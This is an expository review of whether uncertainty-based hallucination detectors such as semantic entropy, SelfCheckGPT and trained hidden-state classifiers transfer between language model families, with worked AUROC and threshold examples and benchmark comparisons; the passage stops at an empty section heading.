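# Whether uncertainty-based hallucination detectors transfer between language model families, and why some models abstain instead of confabulating

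## Confabulation, detection by repeated sampling, and three meanings of transfer

Large language models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution computed from the text so far. They produce fluent answers whether or not their training supplied the facts, and researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that should be high when the answer is likely to be wrong. Some detectors check claims against an outside source. Uncertainty-based detectors instead sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree, or use the probabilities and internal activity behind a single answer.

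Researchers usually test such a detector on a handful of models, but people want to use it on many model families. A model family is a group of models from one developer with a shared design and training lineage, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama or Qwen. It matters in practice whether a detector that works on Llama also works on Claude, because checking it on each new model means grading hundreds of answers. Families also differ in how often their models reply "I don't know", and this changes which answers remain for a detector to score.

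### One question, four replies

The cancer drug sotorasib targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that, given identical instructions, sometimes names G12C as the drug's target and sometimes a different mutant, G12D. They call the wrong answer a confabulation because it is arbitrary as well as false. It depends only on the random seed, the number that starts the model's random draws. In a blog post of the same title, OATML, the Oxford research group behind the study, suggests testing for this by asking again with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes.

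Now suppose that another model answers G12D every time. This is a repeated error, which misleads the reader just as much but can't be detected by asking again. Farquhar and colleagues list several possible causes, including misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and say that their method does not address such cases. The boundary between confabulation and repeated error is a matter of degree. A model that gives G12D nine times in ten is close to making a repeated error, though asking enough times would eventually produce a different answer.

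A more cautious model might reply that it does not know what sotorasib targets. This is an abstention, in which the model declines to give a specific answer because it lacks the knowledge. Another model might reply that it cannot discuss cancer drugs and that the user should see a doctor. This is a safety refusal, and it can come from a model that would have correctly named G12C if its policy had allowed an answer.

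Abstentions and safety refusals can read almost alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of matched prompts to study the difference. One template asks how to find a named target's phone number. The model should say it has no such information if the target is fictional, and refuse on privacy grounds if the target is real and the number is sensitive. "I can't provide that number" could mean either. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals by their reasons, with separate categories for answers that nobody knows and requests that would be illegal to fulfil. By contrast, the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including harm-related refusals.

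The narrower sense of abstention is the useful one for comparing models, because only abstaining for lack of knowledge is a true alternative to confabulating. A model that refuses most medical questions will give few wrong medical answers, but this is not evidence that it distinguishes facts it has learned from facts it hasn't.

### The dispute over the word

Clinicians use "confabulation" for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) base a different definition on this clinical use. They put each question to a model in many paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings, and sort the wrong answers into three classes. If any variant brings out the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If no variant does, they call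 the error a confabulation, provided the model never expresses uncertainty. If it expresses uncertainty under at least one variant, they put the case in a separate class that they do not count as hallucination.

Under this scheme, an answer that varies between G12C and G12D, the 2024 paper's example, is a semantic illusion. A consistent answer of G12D is a confabulation if it also persists when the question is reworded. This nearly reverses the 2024 paper's labels, though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Under both definitions, a model still confabulates if it invents a new function for an obscure protein at each attempt and never gives the right one.

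Anyone can apply the 2024 definition by asking the question again and seeing whether the answers vary, but applying the 2026 definition requires already having the correct answer, because the criterion is whether the model can be brought to it. Classification under the 2026 definition also depends on the instructions in the test. In experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, Kim and colleagues classed 36% of the errors as confabulations in their sense. When they added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, that share fell to 4%, and the share of errors in which the model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

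Researchers have not settled on either usage. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication". The rest of this report uses "confabulation" in its 2024 sense, to mean an arbitrary wrong answer that tends to change when someone asks again, and uses "repeated error" for a wrong answer that stays the same.

### Detection by repeated sampling

Counting different answers overstates disagreement when a model words the same answer in more than one way. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of these three strings, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, is 0.94. Grouping the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which much better reflects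 how little doubt the model has. They named the entropy over meanings semantic entropy. The 2024 study computes it as follows.

1. Sample M answers to the same prompt from the same model, changing only the seed. Farquhar and colleagues use ten, at temperature 1. (Temperature controls how random the draws are; a low value favours the likeliest tokens.) They draw one further answer at temperature 0.1 to stand for the model's best attempt, and this is the answer they grade as right or wrong.
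2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. The algorithm takes the answers one at a time, compares each with one member of every existing group, and opens a new group if nothing matches. A second language model judges the entailment.
3. Compute H = −Σ p log p, where p is a group's share of the probability and the sum runs over the groups. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

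With ten samples, and p taken simply as the share of samples in each group, three cases show the range.

| How the ten answers split | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Seven against three | −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) | 0.61 nats |
| Ten different answers | −10 × (0.1 × ln 0.1) = ln 10 | 2.30 nats |

The calculation doesn't depend on which group of answers is correct. Seven answers of G12C and three of G12D give 0.61, and so does the reverse. Ten repetitions of G12D give 0, as do ten repetitions of the correct answer. Ten replies of "I don't know" also give 0 unless the researchers add a special rule for them. Because the score measures how much the model's answers to a question vary, while the grade applies to a single answer, a correct answer can have a high score.

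The grouping step sometimes merges different answers and sometimes separates answers that agree. OATML found the system treating "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames, even though a correct answer requires distinguishing them. In another case, some samples gave the full date on which a broadcaster launched its digital service and others gave only the year. The algorithm split them into two groups, which made a correct answer look like a confabulation. These errors matter for comparisons between model families because a model that adds detail in some samples and omits it in others would score as more uncertain than a terser model with the same knowledge.

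One of the two versions of p uses token probabilities, with the probability of an answer being the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers have smaller products because they are longer, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them up. They then sum the resulting length-adjusted probabilities within each group and rescale the totals to add to one. If each G12D answer in the seven-to-three split has half the length-adjusted probability of each G12C answer, the groups have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.47. The 2023 paper used an unweighted average of log-probabilities across the groups, and OATML reports much better results since switching to weighting by probability.

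The discrete version ignores token probabilities and counts samples, as in the table. It needs only text, so it works on models whose developers do not expose probabilities, which is why Farquhar and colleagues used it for GPT-4. They found that it performs about as well as the version that uses probabilities. It is often the only choice for comparisons that include closed commercial models.

Counting limits the discrete score, though. Ten samples can split into groups in only 42 ways, so the score takes at most 42 values and can never exceed 2.30, however many answers the model might have produced. McCabe and Huang (2026) point out in *SENECA* that this kind of estimate is too low on average because it leaves out any meaning that doesn't appear in the sample. When a model has more possible answers than the researchers draw samples, some are certain to be missing. A threshold set with ten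 samples therefore can't be assumed to mean the same thing for scores computed with five or twenty, even on the same model. More samples would help, but OATML estimates that the method already takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

SelfCheckGPT, an earlier and still common method, applies the same idea to longer text. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write encyclopedia-style passages about people, then drew twenty more passages from the same prompt and checked each sentence of the original against them. They tried five ways of checking: textual similarity, automatically generated quiz questions, word frequencies, an entailment model's estimate of contradiction, and asking a language model whether a sampled passage supports the sentence. In the last of these, a "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average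 over the samples. The method needs only text, and it doesn't group the samples or compute entropy. On 1,908 hand-labelled sentences, 73% of them at least partly wrong, the yes/no version detected errors with an area under the precision-recall curve of 93.4, compared with 83.2 for GPT-3's own average token probability and 73.0 for guessing. Replacing GPT-3's token probabilities with those of another model, LLaMA-30B, gave 75.4, barely better than guessing, although LLaMA's token entropies gave 80.8. The researchers attribute this to differences in how models generate text, which is an early hint that one family's probabilities are a poor substitute for another's.

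### AUROC, thresholds and coverage

Researchers most often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using the detector also requires a threshold, the score above which it flags an answer as a likely hallucination. The threshold determines the detection rate, which is the share of wrong answers flagged, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers flagged.

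An invented example with five questions shows how these can come apart. Model A gives three right answers and two wrong ones, and so does model B, but B's samples vary more throughout. (A score of 1.03 is what ten samples give when they split five, three and two.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the right answers | 0, 0, 0.61 | 0.61, 0.61, 1.03 |
| Scores of the wrong answers | 0.61, 2.30 | 1.03, 2.30 |
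| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Detection rate at threshold 0.5 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| False-alarm rate at threshold 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Each model has six possible pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in five pairs and ties in the other. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or about 0.92. It is the same for both models because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which is also the same. But a threshold of 0.5 works acceptably on model A and flags every answer from model B. A threshold of 0.8 would give B the same true and false positive rates that A has at 0.5.

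Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer. It falls when the model abstains or when a system withholds answers that its detector flags. Withholding model A's flagged answers lowers coverage from 100% to 40% and raises accuracy on the remaining questions from 60% to 100%. The same rule leaves no answers from model B. Farquhar and colleagues report this tradeoff between coverage and accuracy as "rejection accuracy", the accuracy on the X% of questions where the model is most confident. When the model abstains, researchers must decide whether to count the reply as right, wrong or neither, and their decision can change the AUROC.

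### What "it transfers" can mean

The claim that a hallucination detector transfers between model families can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Ranking transfer is the claim that the detector separates right from wrong answers on a new model, whatever threshold that takes. Benchmarks test this by running one detector on many models, grading each model's answers and computing an AUROC for each model. The 2024 study did this and found AUROCs for semantic entropy between 0.78 and 0.81 across the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families. This is a fairly modest sort of transfer, because all the samples come from the model under test and only the method is reused. Models also make different mistakes, even on identical questions, so a lower AUROC on one model may mean that more of its mistakes are repeated errors, and not that the detector is worse at catching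 confabulations.

Threshold transfer is the stronger claim that a cut-off set on one model keeps its false-alarm and detection rates on another. Testing it requires choosing a threshold on graded answers from one model, then measuring both rates again on the other model with the threshold unchanged. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, ran the equivalent experiment across datasets. For each of 19 uncertainty methods, they picked thresholds that should catch a given share of the errors, then measured how far the share actually caught was from that target. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3-8B, thresholds for semantic entropy missed the target by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the calibration questions were also trivia, and by 7.3 points when they were school mathematics. Several other methods missed by more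 than 20 points after the same change. Bakman and colleagues calibrated and tested within each model, so their results do not show whether thresholds transfer between models, but the same design could be used to test that.

There is some reason to expect thresholds to transfer poorly between models. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) uses an entropy-based threshold to decide how much reasoning a model should do, rather than to detect hallucinations. It sets the threshold at 32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 39 for Qwen2.5-32B, two sizes of the same model series. The paper warns that such values may not suit a new model and gives a procedure for recalibrating them.

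Classifier transfer means that a detector trained on some models also works on a model it was not trained on. To build such a detector, researchers grade a large set of answers from one or more models and train a classifier to predict the grades from token probabilities or from hidden states, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains on two of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and tests on the third. In a preliminary experiment in the same paper, a classifier trained on one model's raw hidden states reached an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.52 on another model, about the same as guessing, while semantic entropy, which needs no training, reached about 0.75. The paper could be cited both for and against the claim that hallucination detectors transfer.

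The choice of measure can also blur the distinction between these claims. *HALT* (2026) trains a small network on the twenty highest token log-probabilities at each step of an answer, and reports that a detector trained on Llama's probabilities does clearly worse when tested on Qwen's, and vice versa. It measures performance with F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and so depends on a threshold. The lower F1 could mean that the classifier ranked the new model's answers badly, or that it ranked them tolerably but the cut-off was in the wrong place. Reporting the AUROC on the new model alongside F1 would help to distinguish these explanations.

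## Benchmarks that run the same detector on many models

The simplest way to test a detector across model families is to run it unchanged on each model's answers and compare the AUROCs. Farquhar and colleagues did this in 2024 with six chat models: LLaMA 2 in three sizes, Falcon in two, and Mistral 7B. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), real Google queries (NQ-Open) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). The models answered in about a sentence, without a supporting passage. Over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy computed from ten samples averaged an AUROC of 0.790.

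Three other detectors scored lower than semantic entropy. Entropy over exact wordings, without grouping by meaning, averaged 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states averaged 0.687. P(True) averaged 0.698. It shows a model its own answer beside some alternatives and uses the probability that the model gives to the word "True". Semantic entropy's score stayed within 0.03 across the three families and across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

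These figures measure how well each detector finds wrong answers of every kind, including errors the model repeats, so Farquhar and colleagues treat them as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy finds confabulations. They checked their grading of the answers against human graders. GPT-4 was not among the six models and was tested separately on 150 claims from biographies it had written. The 30 combinations are therefore evidence about three open-weight families, whose models anyone can download.

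### Ten models and eight datasets

A larger study, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 detectors, including its own calibrated entropy score, on six open-weight models and four GPT models. It used the five datasets from the 2024 study, with a newer version of SQuAD, and added CoQA (questions within a conversation), DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) and GSM8K (multi-step school mathematics). Each model answered up to 500 questions per dataset, with ten samples per question at temperature 1. A language model graded answers as correct or incorrect.

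The paper's appendix gives an AUROC for every pairing. The table shows these scores averaged over the eight datasets for semantic entropy, its discrete version (which only counts samples), and P(True).

| Model | Semantic entropy | Discrete version | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
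| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| *Average, open-weight* | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| *Average, GPT* | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Semantic entropy does about as well on the GPT models as on the open-weight ones, but not very well on either. The gap of 0.02 between the two groups is too small to interpret, because the test conditions also differed. GPT-4.1-nano judged the open-weight answers, while the newer GPT-5.4 judged the GPT answers. The two groups also received different random draws of questions, and the open-weight models generated their graded answers at temperature 0, while the GPT models used 0.7.

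P(True), by contrast, is no better than guessing on the six open-weight models but is clearly the best of these three detectors on the GPT models. A researcher who had tested it only on the open-weight models would have rejected it. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and suggested that it might become more competitive on very capable models.

The averages also don't show that the order of the two groups reverses between two datasets of short factual questions. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy averages 0.70 for the open-weight models and 0.56 for the GPT models. On NQ-Open, it averages 0.53 for the open-weight models and 0.68 for the GPT models. Sampling noise may explain part of this, since the error rate on TriviaQA was as low as 4% in some pairings, or about 20 wrong answers among 500. But NQ-Open produced many more errors, and the gap there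 is about as large.

Within the GPT-4.1 series, where the judge and the questions were the same, semantic entropy works worst on the largest model and best on the smallest. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the discrete version has an AUROC of 0.479, with an error margin of 0.005, where chance would give 0.5. One would expect these numbers if every wrong answer had zero entropy and about 4% of the right answers had some. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.5 × 0.96, or 0.48. Either GPT-4.1 repeated its mistakes in all ten samples, or the entailment model that groups the answers put different worked solutions in the same group. In either case, no threshold could have caught the errors without flagging every answer.

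### Whether detectors keep their rank order

In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) test whether the best detector for Llama is also the best for Qwen. They use Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop, both compressed to 4-bit precision. They use "ranking transfer" to mean that the order of the detectors from best to worst carries over between models. In this report, the term refers to one detector's ordering of a model's answers.

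Mittal and Mittal asked each model 200 TriviaQA questions, drew five samples per question, and graded answers by exact match with a fallback on overlapping words. On Llama, word overlap between samples scored highest (0.836), followed by SelfCheckGPT (0.723), a score based on token probabilities (0.718) and semantic entropy (0.691). On Qwen, semantic entropy scored highest (0.892), followed by token probabilities (0.887), word overlap (0.873) and SelfCheckGPT (0.856). The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.80, and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts".

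The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Four detectors can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 4 of those would give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would look this inverted one time in six. On Qwen, the first and last detectors differ by only 0.036, and the model gave only five correct answers, so each one determines a fifth of the AUROC. The paper reports that the confidence intervals overlap substantially on both models.

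The grading is doubtful too. It marked only 6% of Llama-3.2-3B's TriviaQA answers correct. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, used a language model as judge and measured 64% for the same model on the same dataset. Compression to 4 bits seems unlikely to cause a tenfold drop. A strict text match could easily cause one by failing correct answers for being full sentences, in which case many of the "wrong" answers in the audit were right. Mittal and Mittal found a similar fault in their other dataset, TruthfulQA, where all four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59. They traced it to an automatic grader that passed about 60% of the answers, although published accuracy for such models is below 30%. The same comparison would have cast doubt on their TriviaQA grades.

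*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) provides better evidence that the order changes. This benchmark runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, with full results for two Llama and two Qwen3 models. All the sampling-based detectors use the same five samples per question. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the benchmark drops the abstentions before computing AUROC. The judge in the ten-model grid could not label an answer as an abstention. The table gives averages over the question-answering datasets for four of the detectors. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's own words were under its predictions, and self-evaluation asks the model to judge its answer, much as P(True) does.

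| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.716 | 0.685 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |

Perplexity leads narrowly on both Llama models, by 0.02 and 0.01, while self-evaluation leads on both Qwen3 models, by 0.10 and 0.07. Because the same detector leads on both models in each family, the difference between families is more convincing than it would be with only one model from each. Semantic entropy ranks last of the four detectors on every model, the opposite of what the 2024 study found.

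Phillips and colleagues also found that the better detector depends on the model. They compared discrete semantic entropy, computed from ten samples per question, with a classifier trained separately for each model to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher than the classifier on Llama-3.2-3B (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral-8B (0.82 against 0.75), lower on Qwen3-4B (0.84 against 0.89), and the same on Gemma-3-4B (0.75). They attribute the Qwen result to a large group of answers with near-zero entropy, many of them wrong. Sampling can't reveal these errors because the model repeats them.

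Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, did report a consistent ranking. They tested four Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters in up to five languages, and classifiers that read the model's internals outperformed both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy in every language. But for the factual questions, the classifiers were trained on about 2,000 graded examples of exactly the same form as the test questions, such as "What is the capital of Irion County?". SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which rely on sampling, had no training, so the classifiers' advantage may come mostly from those examples.

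### Models, datasets and experimental set-ups

Three of these studies give enough detail to compare how much semantic entropy's AUROC varies between models with how much it varies between datasets. The table shows the range of the model averages and the range of the dataset averages.

| Study | Between models | Between datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Villani and colleagues | 0.56 to 0.64 (10 models) | 0.52 to 0.66 (8 datasets) |
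| Phillips and colleagues | 0.74 to 0.80 (4 models) | 0.70 to 0.83 (3 datasets) |
| Li and colleagues | 0.58 to 0.60 (4 models) | 0.53 to 0.62 (8 types of task) |

In all three benchmarks, scores vary less between models than between datasets. In the largest benchmark, however, much of the variation between datasets comes from GSM8K, where semantic entropy performs close to chance for every model. Without GSM8K, the dataset averages range from 0.59 to 0.66 and the model averages from 0.58 to 0.66, so neither range is clearly wider.

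A detector's AUROC depends more on the particular pairing of model and dataset than on either one alone, so a claim that semantic entropy works better on Llama than on Qwen should specify the dataset. About 13% of the variance in that grid's 80 AUROCs comes from the model, 31% from the dataset and 56% from the pairing, though perhaps a third of that last share is sampling noise. In an extreme case from *OpenHalDet*, semantic entropy reaches 0.76 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B on the multilingual reading test, even though the two models' averages over all types of task differ by less than 0.03. In Phillips and colleagues' results, Llama has the highest AUROC of the four families on TriviaQA but only the third highest on the two medical datasets.

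The experimental set-up may matter most. The 2024 study and the ten-model grid share five datasets and four models (Llama 2 Chat at 7 and 13 billion parameters, Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B), though the model versions may differ. Semantic entropy averages about 0.62 across these 20 pairings in the grid, while the 2024 study reported 0.78 to 0.81 for the same families. The gap of about 0.17 is twice the largest difference between model averages within the grid.

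The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. Both studies drew ten samples, but the grid put five worked examples before each question, used a different judge, and took its SQuAD questions from a version that includes unanswerable ones. Its TriviaQA questions also seem to have been easier, since error rates were as low as 4%, compared with 28% to 48% in Phillips and colleagues' experiments. The entailment model is probably not the main cause, because Phillips and colleagues used one of the same type and still averaged 0.83 on TriviaQA. Until someone isolates the cause, it isn't safe to compare Llama's AUROC from one paper with GPT's from another and attribute the difference to the models.

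### Access to log-probabilities

Comparisons that include closed commercial models are also limited because users get token log-probabilities only if the company exposes them, and can't work them out from a single reply. GPT-4's interface didn't return them when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but did by the time they published. Villani and colleagues note that some providers still withhold them, which makes their calibrated entropy score unusable on those models.

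Perplexity, P(True) and the standard version of semantic entropy all need log-probabilities. Classifiers such as those of Phillips and colleagues need hidden states, so researchers generally have to run the model themselves. SelfCheckGPT and the discrete version of semantic entropy need only text.

Partial access causes a subtler problem, because the scores it produces are not strictly on the same scale as scores from full access. Villani and colleagues could obtain log-probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens at each position from the GPT models, but for the whole vocabulary from the open-weight models. The entropy of a distribution over 20 tokens can't exceed ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, while the maximum over Llama 2's 32,000 tokens is 10.4. Most of the probability usually falls on a few tokens, so the ordering of answers may hardly change.

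Semantic entropy works about as well without log-probabilities. Across the ten-model grid, the discrete version, which counts samples instead, averages 0.64 and the standard version 0.61. P(True) would lose more accuracy without them, because it depends on the probability of a single word. A researcher could approximate that probability by asking the model many times whether its answer is true and counting the replies, but this requires extra queries.

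Researchers could therefore test the discrete version on Claude, GPT and Gemini with the same questions and the same judge. None of these six studies includes a Claude or Gemini model. The newest GPT models they test are the GPT-4.1 series, released in April 2025, and GPT-5.4 appears only as a judge. Their evidence on sampling-based detectors comes mostly from open-weight models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

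### Equal AUROCs and shared thresholds

All six studies compute a separate AUROC for each model, so they test whether a detector still ranks wrong answers above right ones when applied to a new model. It usually does, but often only slightly better than chance. In the largest grid, semantic entropy scored above 0.5 in 76 of the 80 pairings.

The same figures can't show that a threshold transfers from one model to another. Two models with the same AUROC can need quite different thresholds, as models A and B did in the earlier five-question example, and a benchmark that reports only AUROC doesn't show the difference.

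AUROC also does not account for how often a model is wrong, which affects how likely a flagged answer is to be wrong. In the ten-model grid, error rates ran from 4% to 78% depending on the model and dataset. If a threshold transferred perfectly, catching 60% of wrong answers and flagging 20% of right ones on every model, about one in nine flagged answers would be wrong at the lowest error rate and about nine in ten at the highest. A user who had learned to distrust flagged answers at the highest error rate would discard mostly correct ones at the lowest.

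These benchmarks already contain the scores needed to test directly whether thresholds transfer between models. Phillips and colleagues come closest to such a test. They choose thresholds on one set of questions and check them on another, but they tune and test each threshold on the same model.

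## Experiments that train a detector on one model and test it on another

A trained classifier takes little compute to run because it scores only the answer the user sees, while semantic entropy requires generating about ten more. However, researchers must first grade answers to train the classifier. In *ACTMAP*, Dardini and Calegari (2026) trained one on about 3,800 graded trivia answers from Qwen3-8B. Even with this tenth of their training data, it beat semantic entropy on that model, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.772. If the same classifier also worked on Llama and Mistral, researchers would have to grade answers only once. Most classifiers of this kind fail on other models, but one method from October 2026 does much better.

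### Different coordinates and different entropy ranges

A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). One of the simplest classifiers, the mass-mean probe, separately averages the hidden states for correct and wrong answers, then scores a new answer by how far its state lies along the direction from one average to the other. Each model starts training from random weights, so the 500th number in Llama's state has no particular relation to the 500th in Qwen's. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Llama's direction would therefore rank Qwen's answers more or less at random.

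Token probabilities don't have this problem, because a probability of 0.9 for the most likely token means the same thing in any model. Their typical values can still differ between models. Suppose that one model's tokens average 0.5 nats of entropy in correct answers and 1.0 in wrong ones, while a more confident model's average 0.2 and 0.4. A classifier trained on the first model to flag averages above 0.75 would flag almost none of the second model's answers. Here only the threshold fails, as with models A and B in the earlier example, because entropy is still higher in wrong answers than in correct ones. But a network that combines many such numbers could also rank answers wrongly, because the new model produces combinations that were absent from the network's training data.

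### Hidden-state classifiers on new models

Dardini and Calegari's classifier reads a summary of the model's internal activity while it writes an answer. To make the summary, they record the hidden state at every layer for every token, average neighbouring coordinates and layers, and compute twelve statistics across the answer, such as the mean in each quarter and the overall trend. The summary has the same shape for every model, so a classifier trained on one model can run unchanged on another.

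Dardini and Calegari trained a classifier to detect hallucinations and tested it on twelve pairings of three models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) with four datasets. It averaged an AUROC of 0.825 when trained and tested on the same model and dataset. When they trained it on two of the models and tested it on the third, the average fell to 0.510, barely better than chance (0.5). Semantic entropy, which requires no training, averaged 0.67 on the same twelve pairings.

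Even within the same model series, a classifier trained on one size was not usable on another. A classifier trained on Qwen3-8B scored 0.520 on Qwen3-32B, and the reverse scored 0.517, although a classifier trained on Qwen3-32B itself reached 0.868. The classifier had learned something about each model that generalized across datasets, since one trained on TriviaQA still scored 0.837 on NQ-Open when the model stayed the same. The paper concludes that a new deployment needs graded answers from its own model.

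Deng and colleagues found the same failure in older classifiers. To check whether differences in hidden-state length alone caused it, they ran a pilot study on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, whose hidden states all have the same length. Three kinds of classifier, including the mass-mean probe, worked well on the model they were trained on but fell close to chance on the other two. In the preliminary test where raw hidden states transferred at 0.47 to 0.52, two of the five pairs were models from the same family, which agrees with the Qwen3 result.

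### How CHORD transfers

Deng and colleagues built CHORD to overcome this failure. Their main experiment covers eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks that include trivia, school mathematics, programming and software tool use. They trained the detector on two families and tested it on the third, using each family as the test family in turn. Training and test questions came from the same benchmarks but did not overlap. GPT-4o graded the answers, and abstentions counted as truthful, so part of a detector's AUROC may come from recognising abstentions.

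CHORD takes the hidden states for a few tokens of the answer at a few layers of the model. It pads each hidden state with zeros to a common length and cuts it into blocks. Each block becomes a node in a graph where every node links to every other. A link records how far apart two nodes are in layer, token and block position, and how similar their contents are. A small network learns how much each node should draw on the others, merges the nodes into one vector, and uses that vector to estimate the probability that the answer is truthful.

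The training procedure also simulates testing on a new model. At each step it sets aside one of the training models, updates the detector using the others, and favours updates that also improve detection on the model set aside.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the seven benchmarks. The second column shows the best of four older detectors, all trained on the same two model families.

| New model | Best older trained detector | Semantic entropy | CHORD |
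|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| *Average* | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

CHORD ranks first in all 56 pairings of model and benchmark. Its smallest lead is on programming, where it averages 0.734. The best untrained method there is InterrogateLLM, at 0.694. It asks a model to reconstruct the question from the answer and compares the result with the original.

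Semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.70 is lower than the 0.75 in the paper's preliminary test. That test pooled the seven benchmarks, which can raise an AUROC because a detector gets credit for giving higher scores to a benchmark with more errors. The 0.70 may also understate how well the method works, because Deng and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1, and a lower temperature leaves less disagreement between answers to measure.

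The reasoning behind CHORD's graph can't fully explain why CHORD works. The idea is that distances within a model can be comparable across models whose coordinates don't match. For example, rotating a model's coordinates would change every number in its hidden states but leave the distance between the states for two tokens the same. In the preliminary test, features built from such distances with fixed formulas scored 0.69 to 0.73 when transferred. But those features are averages of hidden states, with weights computed from the distances, so they are still expressed in the model's own coordinates. CHORD's nodes also contain those coordinates.

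The paper's ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) suggest that the training procedure matters about as much as the graph. The average AUROC falls from 0.804 to 0.708 without the network that uses the links, and to 0.727 with the links but ordinary training. Both scores are close to InterrogateLLM's 0.715, so CHORD's advantage depends on having both components.

CHORD still requires graded answers from several models and access to the new model's hidden states. The paper also tests new models and new benchmarks separately, so it does not show how CHORD would do when both the model and the kind of question are unfamiliar. With the model held fixed, CHORD averaged 0.780 on a benchmark absent from its training.

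### The transfers in the PoP paper

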